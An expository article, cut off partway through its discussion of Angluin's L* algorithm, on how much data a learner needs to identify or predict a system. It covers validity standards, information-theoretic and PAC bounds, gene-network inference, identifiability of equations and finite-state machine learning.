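# How much data a valid model of a system needs, and why learned models fail outside their domain

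## What counts as a valid model of a system

A model of a system is anything that lets someone predict what the system will do, such as an equation, a computer program, a trained neural network or a mechanic's feel for an engine. People build models from observations, and so do computers, through machine learning. Statisticians, engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have all asked how many observations a model needs before anyone should rely on it, and how far beyond those observations it can be relied on. The answers depend heavily on what "valid" means, because even for a very simple system, a model can be valid in one sense of the word but not in another.

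A sealed box has a lamp on top and three buttons, red, green and blue. Once a second, an operator holds down some combination of the buttons, or none, and the lamp lights or stays dark. A watcher writes down the combination and the state of the lamp. After an hour, the watcher has 3,600 records. Whether the watcher can fairly claim to know how the box works depends on what they intend to use that knowledge for.

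The box is a *system*, a term for any rule, machine or process that turns its state and its inputs into outputs. A line in the notebook is an *observation*. Whatever the watcher uses to predict the lamp is an *internal model*, and it makes no difference whether that is a sentence in the head, a table on paper or the weights of a neural network. (Machine-learning papers mostly write "world model", and some of them mean something narrower by it.)

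The watcher can consider only some of the conceivable rules, and these make up the *hypothesis class*. Suppose the watcher assumes that the lamp depends only on which buttons are down at that moment. Three buttons make eight combinations, and the lamp may be lit or dark for each, so the class has 2⁸ = 256 rules. The assumption would be wrong if the box counted presses and lit the lamp on every tenth. The lamp would then depend on a *hidden state*, an internal condition that affects later outputs and that nobody outside can observe directly, and none of the 256 rules would be right.

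Often several rules in the class fit the notebook equally well, but the watcher still prefers one. Whatever produces that preference is the *inductive bias*. Trying single-button rules before complicated ones is an inductive bias, and so is a preference for red. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, equate a learning algorithm's inductive bias with the functions it tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data. The bias can therefore be measured by giving the algorithm many small data sets and looking at how it fills in the rest.

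*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write down a system's rules. A table of the box's eight answers takes eight bits. A box with twenty buttons would need a table of 1,048,576 answers, but the rule "the lamp follows red" would be hardly longer than before, since picking out one button among twenty takes less than five bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it.

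### Four standards

Unknown to the watcher, the lamp lights whenever red is down, and green and blue have no effect. A heat-sensitive switch inside the box also cuts off the lamp above 40 °C, but the room has stayed at 20 °C. The operator only ever presses red and blue together.

A model should at least fit the record. A table of clock times fits it perfectly (lit at 10:00:07, dark at 10:00:08, and so on for 3,600 entries) but has no entry for the next second. Simulation modellers have long distinguished this kind of fit from validation. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) uses "calibration" only for adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with a data set. He also traces to 1972 the demand that ecologists compare a model with independent data, meaning data not used to build it.

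Predicting new cases from the same conditions is harder, and machine-learning researchers routinely test for it by holding back part of their data. "The same conditions" means the same *training distribution*, which is the range of conditions, with their frequencies, that the learner's data came from. Suppose the watcher drops the clock times and adopts the rule "the lamp lights when blue is down". It fits every line, and it will be right tomorrow and next week as long as the same operator sits at the box. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that when the cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, suitable algorithms provably converge to the lowest achievable error.

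Then the watcher walks over and presses blue alone. The lamp stays dark, so the blue rule fails at the first attempt. Pressing the button is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes by itself. Schölkopf and colleagues give a real example in which the frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although changing the stork population would not change the birth rate. More watching would never have exposed the blue rule, because the operator habitually uses only four of the eight button combinations. Whether the watcher takes notes for an hour or a year, the other four outcomes remain unknown, and 2⁴ = 16 rules still fit the notebook. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the general point that the distribution of passively observed data is compatible with several different causal structures,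 however elaborate the learning method.

Suppose the watcher now tries all eight combinations and concludes that the lamp lights when red is down. This rule holds whichever buttons anyone presses. But in August the box stands in the sun, its inside reaches 45 °C, and the lamp stays dark for every combination. Nobody had recorded the box in such heat. In their taxonomy of models, Schölkopf and colleagues group prediction under intervention with prediction under *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which someone trained a model and those in which someone uses it. This grouping is reasonable for many purposes, since the watcher could have intervened on temperature too. But people can only experiment on variables they have noticed, and the watcher did not think of heating the box. A model may therefore pass every experiment its builder could devise and still fail when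 a variable the builder overlooked changes.

So calling a model "valid" is incomplete unless we also state, as Rykiel does, a performance standard, the conditions and the intended use. If the context changes, the model needs to be validated again, but failing in the new context does not make it invalid in the old one. By this definition, the blue rule is valid for forecasting the lamp while the operator is on duty, but useless for switching the lamp on. A model's *domain of applicability* is the set of conditions in which its predictions stay within a stated error. The red rule's domain ends at 40 °C.

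### Prediction without identification

*Identification* means finding the system's actual rule, or one that behaves identically on every input, whereas prediction only requires correct outputs on typical inputs. Identification does not reveal the system's wiring, because infinitely many circuits would light a lamp when the red button is down, and no record of presses and flashes could show which one is inside.

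Martens and Put (1999) draw a related distinction in *A Theory of Structural Model Validity in Simulation*. They call a model structurally valid when it has the right parts and the right causal relations among them, and behaviourally valid when its output agrees with the real process. They hold that the right structure guarantees the right behaviour, but not the reverse. Their example is a machine that serves one item a minute while a new item joins the queue every half minute. Once the queue holds more than five items, the machine works four times as fast until the queue is empty. If the queue starts out empty, a model with a constant working speed matches this system exactly for the first five minutes, even though its structure is wrong from the start. Rykiel recounts that the ecologist Caswell argued in 1976 that people can correctly validate a model as a predictor and also correctly refute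 it as a theory.

Vafa and colleagues produced the same split in a neural network. They simulated planets orbiting their suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the planets' positions. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on the planet. A few examples should have been enough if the network had a bias towards Newtonian mechanics, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would reproduce those predictions, they got a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each slice of the data.

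This result is only weak evidence that the network was incompetent, because its original task did not require Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet moved as if alone with its sun, and Kepler's geometry, which involves no forces, is enough to continue such an orbit. The experiment does show that excellent prediction, even on new solar systems, was no evidence that the network had found the law that generated its data.

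### The size of a record and what it carries

A long record can contain little information about the rule. Suppose the operator falls asleep, and for eleven and a half days the notebook fills with a million copies of the same line, showing no button down and the lamp dark. At three bits for the buttons and one for the lamp, that is four million bits of data. But it shows what the lamp does for only one combination out of eight. This cuts the candidate rules from 256 to 128, a gain of one bit, which the first line alone supplied. Eight lines, one for each combination, would have identified the rule. The operator's working hour produced 3,600 lines that carry four bits about the rule.

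These figures depend on the hypothesis class and assume that the lamp never misfires. If it sometimes misfires, the watcher can estimate how often from repeated readings. If the class includes rules that change with time, each further second of darkness excludes a change at that second. Repetition can help resolve doubts about misfires and changes over time, but not the watcher's doubts about the other seven combinations.

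### What a learner would have to contain

So far the test of a model has been its predictions. One can also open up the learner and ask what is inside. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a formal definition for neural networks. Let W be the world, meaning the whole source of the data, and let an observation function α turn a state of W into an input, as a camera turns a scene into pixels. The first layers of the network, f₁, turn the input into a pattern of internal activations, and the later layers turn the activations into an output. The activations contain a model if there is a simplified image M of the world, a simple function φ from W to M and a simple function g from the activations to M, such that

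φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. W is the real living room, and M is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. If a linear formula applied to the activations yields the position on the plan, the network contains the plan. The definition requires g to be simple because otherwise one could choose any g, define φ as whatever came out, and find a model in every network.

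Further conditions rule out trivial successes. If a network predicts the lamp's state from a fixed camera's picture of the box, a linear formula applied to its activations may well give the state of the red button. But so may a linear formula applied to the raw picture, because the pixels at that spot change when the button goes down. Li and colleagues call a model "learned" only if no comparably simple function extracts it directly from the input. It is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the output either, and "causal" if it determines some varying aspect of the network's output. Testing for causality requires an experiment, and they cite one from 2017. Radford and colleagues had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they held that neuron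 at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

Accuracy alone does not satisfy the definition. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no use in calling that a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues instead judge a network by its behaviour on new tasks, because the internals of large networks are hard to read and may not reflect what the network does with new data. Both approaches have merit, but they can give different results for the same network.

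The 2025 definition is also deliberately weak. M has to represent the current state of the world, but not how an action would change it. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the more usual meaning, an internal predictor of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. A network could meet the weaker definition and still be unable to predict what happens when someone presses blue alone. Li and colleagues also allow for "local" models, which work for only some of the world's states, and they speculate that general-purpose systems will contain nothing better.

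*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a philosophical account in which an agent systematically understands a property of a target system when four conditions hold. First, the agent contains an adequate model of some aspect of the system. Second, the model tracks the property without memorising it. Third, stable "bridge principles", such as a camera and the fixed routine that processes its images, connect the model's terms to the system. Fourth, the agent can itself derive the property, at least roughly, from the model.

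The ban on memorising rests on Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern, one that admits a description shorter than a full listing of the data and that supports prediction. Freeborn makes it precise with description lengths. If L(H) is the length of a hypothesis and L(D | H) the length of what remains to be specified about the data once one has the hypothesis, then real compression requires

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

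Copying out the lamp column of the watcher's notebook takes 3,600 bits, one per line. The rule "lit when red is down" takes a handful of bits, and together with the button columns it determines the whole lamp column. The table of clock times saves no bits, and it grows with every new line.

On this account, understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could predict the positions of planets over short periods by interpolating between his measurements, Kepler could derive their positions from elliptical orbits, and Newton could derive those orbits from a law of force.

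The rule "lit when blue is down" compresses the notebook exactly as well as the red rule. Freeborn anticipates this kind of case by treating compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and also requiring that predictions stay stable when features irrelevant to the property vary. But he says that which variations belong in the test depends on one's interests. The watcher with the blue rule understands the lamp if the test includes only what the operator does anyway, but not if it includes pressing the blue button alone. Freeborn mentions a causal kind of understanding that would settle the question but doesn't develop it, so his account leaves the same ambiguity that the box was designed to show.

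Two separate questions remain. The first is how many observations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence, which theorists call the *sample complexity*. *The sample complexity of computational inverse problems*, an introduction to fitting computational models to observed behaviour, stresses that this number is a property of the kind of system under study and limits every learning method. If it grows exponentially with the size of the system, the watcher cannot get around it with a better fitting procedure. The introduction also notes that theorists usually assume test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so even an exact answer applies only to the operator's ordinary working day. The second question is how far a model holds outside the conditions that produced its data, such as when blue is pressed alone or the box is out in the sun.

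## Counting the observations needed when nothing is hidden

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of black or white cells that changes in steps. A fixed table gives each cell's next colour based only on its current colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, called neighbourhoods, and the table assigns one of two colours to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables, as many as there were candidate rules for the lamp box. The automaton is easier to reason about than the box because nothing in it is hidden, and anyone who sees two consecutive rows can read a table entry from every cell.

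### The information floor

Naming one of N equally likely rules takes log₂ N bits, which comes to 8 bits for the automaton. How much of that a single observation can supply depends on how uncertain its outcome was beforehand. The standard measure of this uncertainty is *entropy*. If an outcome has possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

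An outcome with two possible values has an entropy of one bit when both are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90%, and zero when the learner already knows what will happen. If whoever chose the inputs did not know the rule, the learner can find out about it only through the outcomes, so on average an observation cannot remove more uncertainty about the rule than there was about its outcome. With two possible outcomes per observation, m observations supply at most m bits, so a learner needs at least log₂ N observations to be sure of identifying the rule. With k possible outcomes, it needs at least log₂ N / log₂ k.

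In the automaton, the learner gains exactly one bit from observing a new neighbourhood, because half of the remaining tables turn the cell black and half turn it white. Observing the same neighbourhood again adds no information. The learner therefore needs at least eight observations, and eight are enough if they are all different. All eight can come from a single tick. If the row is a ring of eight cells coloured 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, with 0 for white and 1 for black, each neighbourhood occurs exactly once, so the next row gives the whole table.

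Random neighbourhoods take longer because some of them repeat. Once the learner has seen j of the eight, the next draw is new with probability (8 − j)/8, so the average wait for a new one is 8/(8 − j) draws. Adding up the waits gives

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 21.7,

or about 22 draws on average, of which the last missing neighbourhood alone accounts for eight. To have a 95% chance of seeing all eight, the learner needs 38 draws.

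An automaton running without intervention computes each row from the one before, so its rows are not random draws. If the starting row is all white and the table keeps white neighbourhoods white, every later row is white too. As in the sleeping operator's notebook, only the first entry is informative, and the other seven cases never appear.

### A guarantee for random examples

Often a learner does not need the exact rule and would settle for predictions that are nearly always right. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook, set up the problem with someone who has tasted some papayas and wants to predict from colour and softness whether the next one will be good. The training data are a finite sequence of labelled cases, and the learner has to output a rule that labels new ones. When the hypothesis class is finite, the learner can rely on the following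 number of examples:

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Here m is the number of examples, N is the number of rules in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. The error rate that the learner will tolerate on new cases from the same source is ε, and δ is the tolerated probability of ending up with a worse rule. Velegkas (2018), who gives this bound in a set of lecture slides, explains why neither tolerance can be zero. The learner needs δ because a random sample might contain the same point over and over, and ε because even an ordinary finite sample may miss some details of its source.

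A rule is bad if it is wrong on at least a share ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are fewer than N bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below N·e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula. The argument assumes that the true rule is in the class, that the data contain no errors, that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the test cases, and that the learner picks a rule that fits every example.

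For the automaton at 99% accuracy and 95% confidence, the formula gives (ln 256 + ln 20)/0.01, or about 854 examples. This is far more than the 38 random draws that would probably reveal the entire table. Most of the gap arises because the guarantee covers every possible source of examples, including one in which some neighbourhood turns up only once in a hundred draws. If all eight neighbourhoods are equally common, a table with a single wrong entry errs on an eighth of all draws, so an error rate below 1/8 means no errors. Setting ε to 1/8 reduces the number to 69. The rest of the gap arises because the proof adds up each wrong table's chance of fitting all the examples, as if no two wrong tables could fit them at once.

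### What assumed structure saves

A table for 20 binary inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, and if any table is possible, identifying the right one takes at least 1,048,576 bits. Covering every entry by random draws would take about 15 million observations on average. Now suppose at most two of the 20 inputs matter, but the learner does not know which ones. There are 190 pairs of inputs, and a pair can determine the output in 16 ways. Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara (2000), in *Algorithms for Identifying Boolean Networks and Related Biological Networks*, sort these into two constants, four functions that copy or invert one input, two that test whether the inputs are the same or different, four of the "and" type and four of the "or" type. That makes at most 190 × 16 = 3,040 candidates, which lowers the minimum to under 12 bits. Some candidates are duplicates, since "always off" is the same rule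 for every pair, and removing them leaves 1,942.

For 99% accuracy at 95% confidence, the general formula now gives about 1,057 examples, compared with 73 million for the unrestricted table. If all input combinations are equally likely, 37 examples are enough to identify the rule with 95% confidence, because any two different rules of this kind disagree on at least a quarter of the combinations, so each example has at least a one-in-four chance of ruling out any given wrong candidate. Nearly all of the reduction from 73 million comes from the assumption that only two inputs matter, which was not derived from the observations.

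Just (2007), in *Data requirements of reverse-engineering algorithms*, proved what happens without any such assumption. He was concerned with networks of chemicals in cells, where measurements are expensive and a huge number of models usually fit the available data. In his framework there are n chemicals, each at one of |F| levels, and the levels at one moment determine the levels at the next. If every conceivable network is equally likely and the data consist of m different states with their successors, then any algorithm that returns a network consistent with the data is exactly right with probability

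|F|^(n(m − |F|ⁿ)).

The exponent counts the unmeasured table entries, each of which the algorithm has to guess. For the automaton's single table, the same reasoning gives a chance of 2^(m − 8), which is one in eight after five different neighbourhoods. No algorithm can improve on this. With 20 chemicals at two levels each and 100 measured states, the chance is one in 2 to the power of about 21 million.

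The theorem requires the experimenter to choose all the starting states before measuring anything, so it does not cover data from a system left running. Knowing how such data came about can help a little, as Just shows. If the system ran undisturbed for two steps before the first measurement, the first measured state must be one that the network can reach in two steps. Discarding networks that cannot reach it in two steps roughly doubles the probability of success, although Just concedes that this probability was extremely low to begin with.

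### Examples chosen by a teacher

A teacher who knows the rule can pick examples for the learner. The *teaching dimension* of a hypothesis class is the number of examples the teacher needs for the hardest rule in the class, when the learner only discards rules that don't fit. For the automaton it is eight, because if the teacher left out any neighbourhood, two tables would remain that differ only in that entry. Choosing the examples therefore avoids the repeats that occur in random draws, but the learner still needs all eight.

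In other classes a teacher does much better. Suppose a box has 20 buttons and a lamp that lights exactly when one particular button is pressed. The teacher presses only that button, the lamp lights, and this one example rules out the other 19. A learner experimenting alone could press half of the remaining candidates each time and would need up to five trials. With random combinations, in which each button is pressed half the time, nine examples are enough to identify the button with 95% confidence.

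The floor applies only when whoever chooses the input does not know the rule. Someone who presses a single button at random has a 1 in 20 chance of lighting the lamp. Seeing it light gives log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, but the average over all attempts is only 0.29 bits. The teacher knows the rule and can light the lamp every time, so one example with two possible outcomes appears to supply 4.3 bits, more than the floor allows. An expert's lessons are therefore a poor guide to how much data a learner would need when observing the same system alone.

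### Gene networks

Biologists face the problem of the 20 inputs on a much larger scale when they try to work out which genes switch which others on and off. In a Boolean network, the simplest model of this, every gene is either on or off, and its next state is a fixed function of the present states of some of the genes. Each observation pairs the state of the whole network with its state one step later, so a network of n genes has 2ⁿ possible observations. Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara (1999), in *Identification of genetic networks from a small number of gene expression patterns*, proved that if the number of genes controlling any one gene has a fixed limit, a number of observations proportional to log n is necessary and sufficient to identify the network with high probability. In their computer experiments, about 100 observations were enough for a network of 100,000 genes with at most two controllers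 each.

The counting from the last few pages supports this figure, even though it seems implausibly small. With 100,000 possible controllers, a gene has about 50 billion candidate rules, or nearly 36 bits. Each pair includes the next state of every gene, so it supplies at most one bit about each gene's rule, and at least 36 pairs are necessary. The elimination argument that gave 37 examples for 20 inputs gives about 137 pairs here for 95% confidence in the whole network. *The sample complexity of computational inverse problems* classes this kind of growth as very easy, because each additional observation multiplies the size of the system that one can fit.

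Biologists have not been able to work out the human gene network from 100 measurements. The blog post *How much data?* (2020) gives three reasons. First, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of controllers per gene. Two controllers have four combinations, while five have 32. Second, the proof requires widely varied cell states, ideally sampled at random from all possible states, but most laboratories study a single process in depth, such as the development of the thymus. Third, the proof assumes that someone has measured every relevant molecule. The post suggests sampling many different cell types instead of one type densely. Measurement error is another problem, and *On Learning Gene Regulatory Networks* warns that methods that assume noise-free data may give unpredictable results. Even with perfect data, computation would remain a problem. Akutsu and colleagues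 show in a later paper that identification is NP-hard when the number of controllers has no fixed limit, so no known method is fast in every case.

The amount of data needed also depends on which rules the learner prefers. Just shows this with an algorithm by Laubenbacher and Stigler that writes each gene's rule as a polynomial. Many polynomials fit the data, and the algorithm returns the simplest, where "simplest" depends on a ranking that the user supplies. One type of ranking orders the genes, and the algorithm then avoids high-ranked genes wherever low-ranked ones can account for the data. Suppose that at most k genes control the gene in question and that the measured states are random. With the best ranking of this type, the expected number of data points needed depends on k but not on the size of the network. If a preliminary analysis of the data has to find the ranking, the number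 grows with the logarithm of the network's size. With a random ranking it grows exponentially, because the algorithm keeps fitting the data with complicated polynomials in irrelevant genes that happen to rank low. Only the inductive bias differs among the three cases. Just also warns that an algorithm that relies too heavily on prior assumptions will miss real networks that violate them.

### Equations with unknown constants

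Counting candidates does not work for a system with continuously adjustable constants, such as the friction in a pendulum or the rate of a chemical reaction, because there are infinitely many possible values and ln N is infinite. A finite number of experiments can still be enough. Sontag (2001) proved this in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*, for an observer who knows the form of the equations but not the values of r constants in them. If some experiment can distinguish two settings of the constants, then at least one experiment in a randomly chosen set of 2r + 1 will distinguish them.

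His example is a cell that makes an enzyme from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the gene's instructions. The unknowns are the starting amounts of both substances, their two rates of decay and the strength of the feedback, so r = 5. The observer measures only the RNA, at 11 random times. These readings provide all the information that such measurements can give, but that may not be enough to determine all five unknowns. The amount of RNA stays at 1 for infinitely many settings of the unknowns, and no number of readings can distinguish these settings. If the experimenter can also add a chosen amount of a substance that neutralises the enzyme, every pair of settings becomes distinguishable, and 11 random experiments determine all five unknowns.

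The number 2r + 1 comes from counting dimensions. Two settings of r constants have 2r coordinates between them, and requiring both settings to give the same reading in an experiment imposes one equation on those coordinates. A few isolated pairs may still satisfy all the equations from 2r experiments, but one more random experiment almost certainly separates them. Many systems need fewer experiments, but Sontag constructed systems for which no set of 2r is enough. If a typical setting only has to be distinguished from others close to it, r well-chosen experiments are enough.

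The theorem requires exact measurements. An exact real number contains infinitely many bits, which is how so few readings can single out one setting among infinitely many, but real instruments give a limited number of digits. The equations must also be *analytic*, meaning that a convergent power series represents them near every point. Exponentials and sines qualify, but abrupt switches do not, and Sontag shows that smoothness alone isn't enough. For example, a device might give no response until a dial passes an unknown threshold, after which the response rises smoothly from zero. Setting the dial between any two possible thresholds tells them apart. But for any finite list of dial settings, all thresholds above the highest setting produce the same record of zeros, so no fixed number of experiments is sufficient even though only one constant is unknown. The heat-sensitive switch in the lamp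 box posed the same difficulty, since no readings taken below 40 °C could locate it.

### Learning programs at a dice game

The undated blog post *What Rose Petals Teach Us about Induction* reports how many examples several learning programs needed to learn one small rule. In the game Petals Around the Rose, someone rolls five dice and announces a number, and the other players try to work out the rule that produces it. The dot in the centre of a face is the rose, and the dots around it are petals. A three counts as two, a five counts as four, and every other face counts as zero. The programs received the five numbers on the dice and the correct answer, and were then tested on new rolls until they made no mistakes.

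| Program | Examples needed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the five numbers | never succeeds | the answer rises or falls steadily with each number |
| General-purpose neural network | more than 1,000 | the answer is a smooth function of five numbers |
| Decision trees | an intermediate number | yes-or-no questions about single dice lead to the answer |
| Linear regression with a separate value for each face of each die | an intermediate number | each die contributes independently |
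| Linear regression on how many dice show each face | 6 | only the counts matter |
| Deep Sets, a neural network that ignores order | 6 | the order of the dice does not matter |

Counting the unknowns explains several of these results. The regression on face counts has six unknown values, one for each face, and six suitable rolls give six equations. The version with separate values for each die has 26 independent unknowns because it has to learn the same rule five times. The general-purpose network needed over a thousand examples, even after an automatic search through hundreds of configurations for the best one.

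The comparison covers only one game, and the figure of six understates how much information the two winners used. The post acknowledges that choosing to count faces practically solves the problem before any learning starts, so part of the information came from a person who knew the rule. The same assumptions would also make some other games impossible to learn. If the answer depended only on the first die, a program that ignores order could not learn the rule from any amount of data. Perfect scores also did not show that any program had grasped the idea of a rose. The post describes a twelve-sided die whose dots are arranged differently, so that the formula "one less than the number, for odd numbers only" gives the wrong answers. A person who understood the rose could still play, but none of the programs could, because they had received only numbers.

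### People and twelve-step sequences

People can fail to find a rule even when the data they see determine it. In *On the complexity of forming mental models* (*Quantitative Economics*, 2024), Kendall and Oprea showed online participants a sequence of twelve letters, each *a* or *b*, with an output of *x* or *y* after each one. A deterministic machine with two or three internal states produced the outputs. Participants then saw twelve more inputs and predicted the output for each, earning 35 cents for every correct answer. In the main version, with 99 participants, only one machine with fewer than four states fitted the first twelve steps. If machines that differ only by swapped letters count as one type, there are four types with two states and 356 with three. Identifying the type therefore takes under nine bits, and twelve outputs can supply up to twelve.

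Participants found the rule, meaning they predicted at least 11 of 12 outputs correctly, in only 41% of cases. The rate was 76% when outputs alternated regardless of the input and 5% for the hardest machine. The length of the rules did not explain these differences well. A three-state machine that ignored its inputs and repeated a fixed pattern had a success rate of 73%, but only 22% of participants mastered a two-state machine whose output flipped after every *a* and stayed the same after every *b*. Kolmogorov complexity and entropy were also poor predictors of difficulty, with correlations well below 0.5. Two measures of the work of applying a rule had correlations over two thirds: how finely a person has to divide the possible histories to predict the next output, and how many past inputs and outputs the person has to attend to.

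A second version, with 101 participants, used sequences that fitted several machines. When people found one that worked, it was the simplest by these measures more than two thirds of the time, compared with less than a third for random choice. This preference is an inductive bias towards rules that are easy to use over rules that are short to write down. People could also follow rules they could not state. Across both versions, participants described a correct rule in words only 65% as often as they predicted correctly from one.

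Inattention is unlikely to explain the failures, since 94% of participants found at least one rule, and those who found the hard rules generally found the easy ones too. But everyone saw exactly twelve steps before predicting, so the results measure only how often people find a rule from data that are sufficient in principle. The experiment didn't test how many more steps the unsuccessful participants would have needed.

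## Identifying a machine whose internal state is hidden

The machines in Kendall and Oprea's experiment had two or three internal states that the participants could not see. Hidden states make each observation harder to use, because the observer doesn't know which entry of the rule table it belongs to. The same button may light the lamp at one moment and not at the next. In the cellular automaton, every cell showed one entry of the table.

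A *finite-state machine* has a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs and two fixed tables. One table gives the next state for every combination of state and input, and the other gives the output for every state. An observer sees only the inputs and outputs. For example, a box with a button and a lamp might have ten states arranged in a ring, with each press moving it to the next state. If the lamp is lit in only one state, it lights on every tenth press, and an observer who stops after eight presses may never see it lit.

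### Moore's thought experiments

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could find out about a machine without seeing its internal state. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes his set-up, in which the experimenter feeds a finite sequence of inputs to a copy of the machine, watches the outputs and tries to infer which state the copy started in.

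Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine among all possible machines. Suppose an experimenter presses a machine's buttons 1,000 times and records its responses. A second machine could copy the first for 1,000 presses, counting them, and then give the opposite responses. Both machines would produce the same record over those 1,000 presses. But the counter gives the second machine roughly a thousand times as many states as the first, so the experimenter can rule it out if they know in advance the maximum number of states the machine may have.

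If that limit is n, and the watcher can reset the box to its starting state, a finite experiment is enough. Two boxes with at most n states each must show a difference within 2n − 2 presses if they differ at all. To see why, we can list the states of both boxes together and group them by whether the lamp is lit. We then split the groups by what the lamp does after each possible press, after each pair of presses, and so on. Once an extra press splits no group, no later press will. There are at least two groups at first and at most 2n at the end, so the splitting stops after at most 2n − 2 presses. With two buttons, the watcher can therefore identify the box by trying all 2²ⁿ⁻² sequences of that length, which is 16 sequences for three states and about 1.1 trillion for 21.

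Many machines share the box's behaviour, and the natural one to look for is the smallest. Calude and colleagues prove that it is unique apart from the names of its states.

Moore also found a machine whose starting state no single experiment can reveal, even to someone who knows both tables. It has four states:

| State | Lamp | Next state after red | Next state after blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dark | D | C |
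| B | dark | A | C |
| C | dark | D | D |
| D | lit | B | B |

Suppose the box starts in A. The lamp is dark, so the watcher can rule out D. If the watcher presses red, the lamp lights, which rules out B. But the lamp would also have lit if the box had started in C, and the box would be in D either way, so no later press can reveal which of the two it started in. If the watcher presses blue instead, the lamp stays dark, which rules out C. But the box is now in C whether it started in A or B, so the watcher can no longer tell those two apart. The watcher would have to press red first to tell A from B and blue first to tell A from C, and can't do both. Calude and colleagues say this has suggested a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Unlike an experimenter in quantum mechanics, however, a watcher with two copies of the box in the same state could identify that state by pressing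 red on one and blue on the other.

The watcher can make predictions without knowing the starting state. After one press of red, the lamp's record shows which state the box is in now: D if the lamp went from dark to lit, A if it stayed dark, and B if it went from lit to dark. The tables then determine everything that follows.

### The combination lock

A lock with two keys, 0 and 1, and a 20-digit code has 21 states, numbered 0 to 20 by how many correct digits have been entered so far. A wrong digit sends it back to state 0. The lock opens in state 20, and the next digit closes it and returns it to state 0. Nothing on the outside shows how many correct digits have been entered.

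A lock with a 20-bit code has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible codes. A burglar who resets the lock before each attempt and never repeats a code needs about 524,000 attempts on average. No plan does better on average, because each failed attempt rules out only one code. Twenty attempts would be enough if each supplied one bit of information, but the first supplies only about 0.00002 bits on average because it is almost sure to fail. If the lock clicked after every correct digit, the burglar would need at most 20 attempts to find the code. *Fitting Finite Automata* (2026), a blog review of the subject, attributes the difficulty of learning these machines to this lack of feedback before the end of the sequence.

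Ron and Rubinfeld conclude in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (1997) that every algorithm that aims at exact identification takes exponential time on some combination lock.

Prediction, however, is easy. The model "the lock never opens" is right about all but one of the 1,048,576 sequences of 20 digits. By the guarantee for finite hypothesis classes, about 1,700 random attempts are enough for 99% accuracy with 95% confidence. The lock will almost certainly stay shut throughout those attempts, leaving more than 99.8% of the codes possible. The watcher can therefore predict almost perfectly while having barely narrowed down the code, and the model would be useless to a burglar, who needs the one sequence it gets wrong.

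### Angluin's algorithm

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed that a learner can identify a machine exactly with a modest number of questions if it can ask two kinds. In a *membership query*, the learner asks for the output after a chosen sequence of inputs. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a complete model and asks whether the model is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a *counterexample*, a sequence for which the model and the machine give different outputs. The version of Angluin's algorithm, L*, shown below is from the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (Worrell, 2017) and includes refinements by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire.

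The learner keeps a list of histories that lead to different states and a list of tests, which are inputs it can add to a history. It treats two histories as leading to the same state until some test produces different outputs after them.

Suppose the lamp is lit when the number of red presses since the last reset is 2, 5, 8 and so on, and blue presses have no effect. This machine has three states, but the learner isn't given that number. It first checks the lamp after a reset, after one red press and after one blue press, and the lamp is dark each time. These checks show no sign of a second state, so the learner proposes a one-state model in which the lamp is always dark. The teacher rejects the model and gives the counterexample "red, red", after which the lamp is lit.

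The learner now looks for the model's mistake. According to the model, the box is back in its starting state after one red press, so a second red press should have the same effect as the first. But the first press leaves the lamp dark and the second lights it. The first press must therefore lead to a new state, and pressing red once more distinguishes that state from the starting state. When a counterexample is long, the learner can find the mistake by repeatedly halving the stretch that must contain it.

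Next the learner applies the new test to every history on its list and to every history that is one press longer. It finds that "red, red" matches neither known state, so it adds a third and extends the table again:

| Presses since the reset | Lamp now | Lamp after one more red | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | dark | dark | first |
| red | dark | lit | second |
| red, red | lit | dark | third |
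| blue | dark | dark | first |
| red, blue | dark | lit | second |
| red, red, red | dark | dark | first |
| red, red, blue | lit | dark | third |

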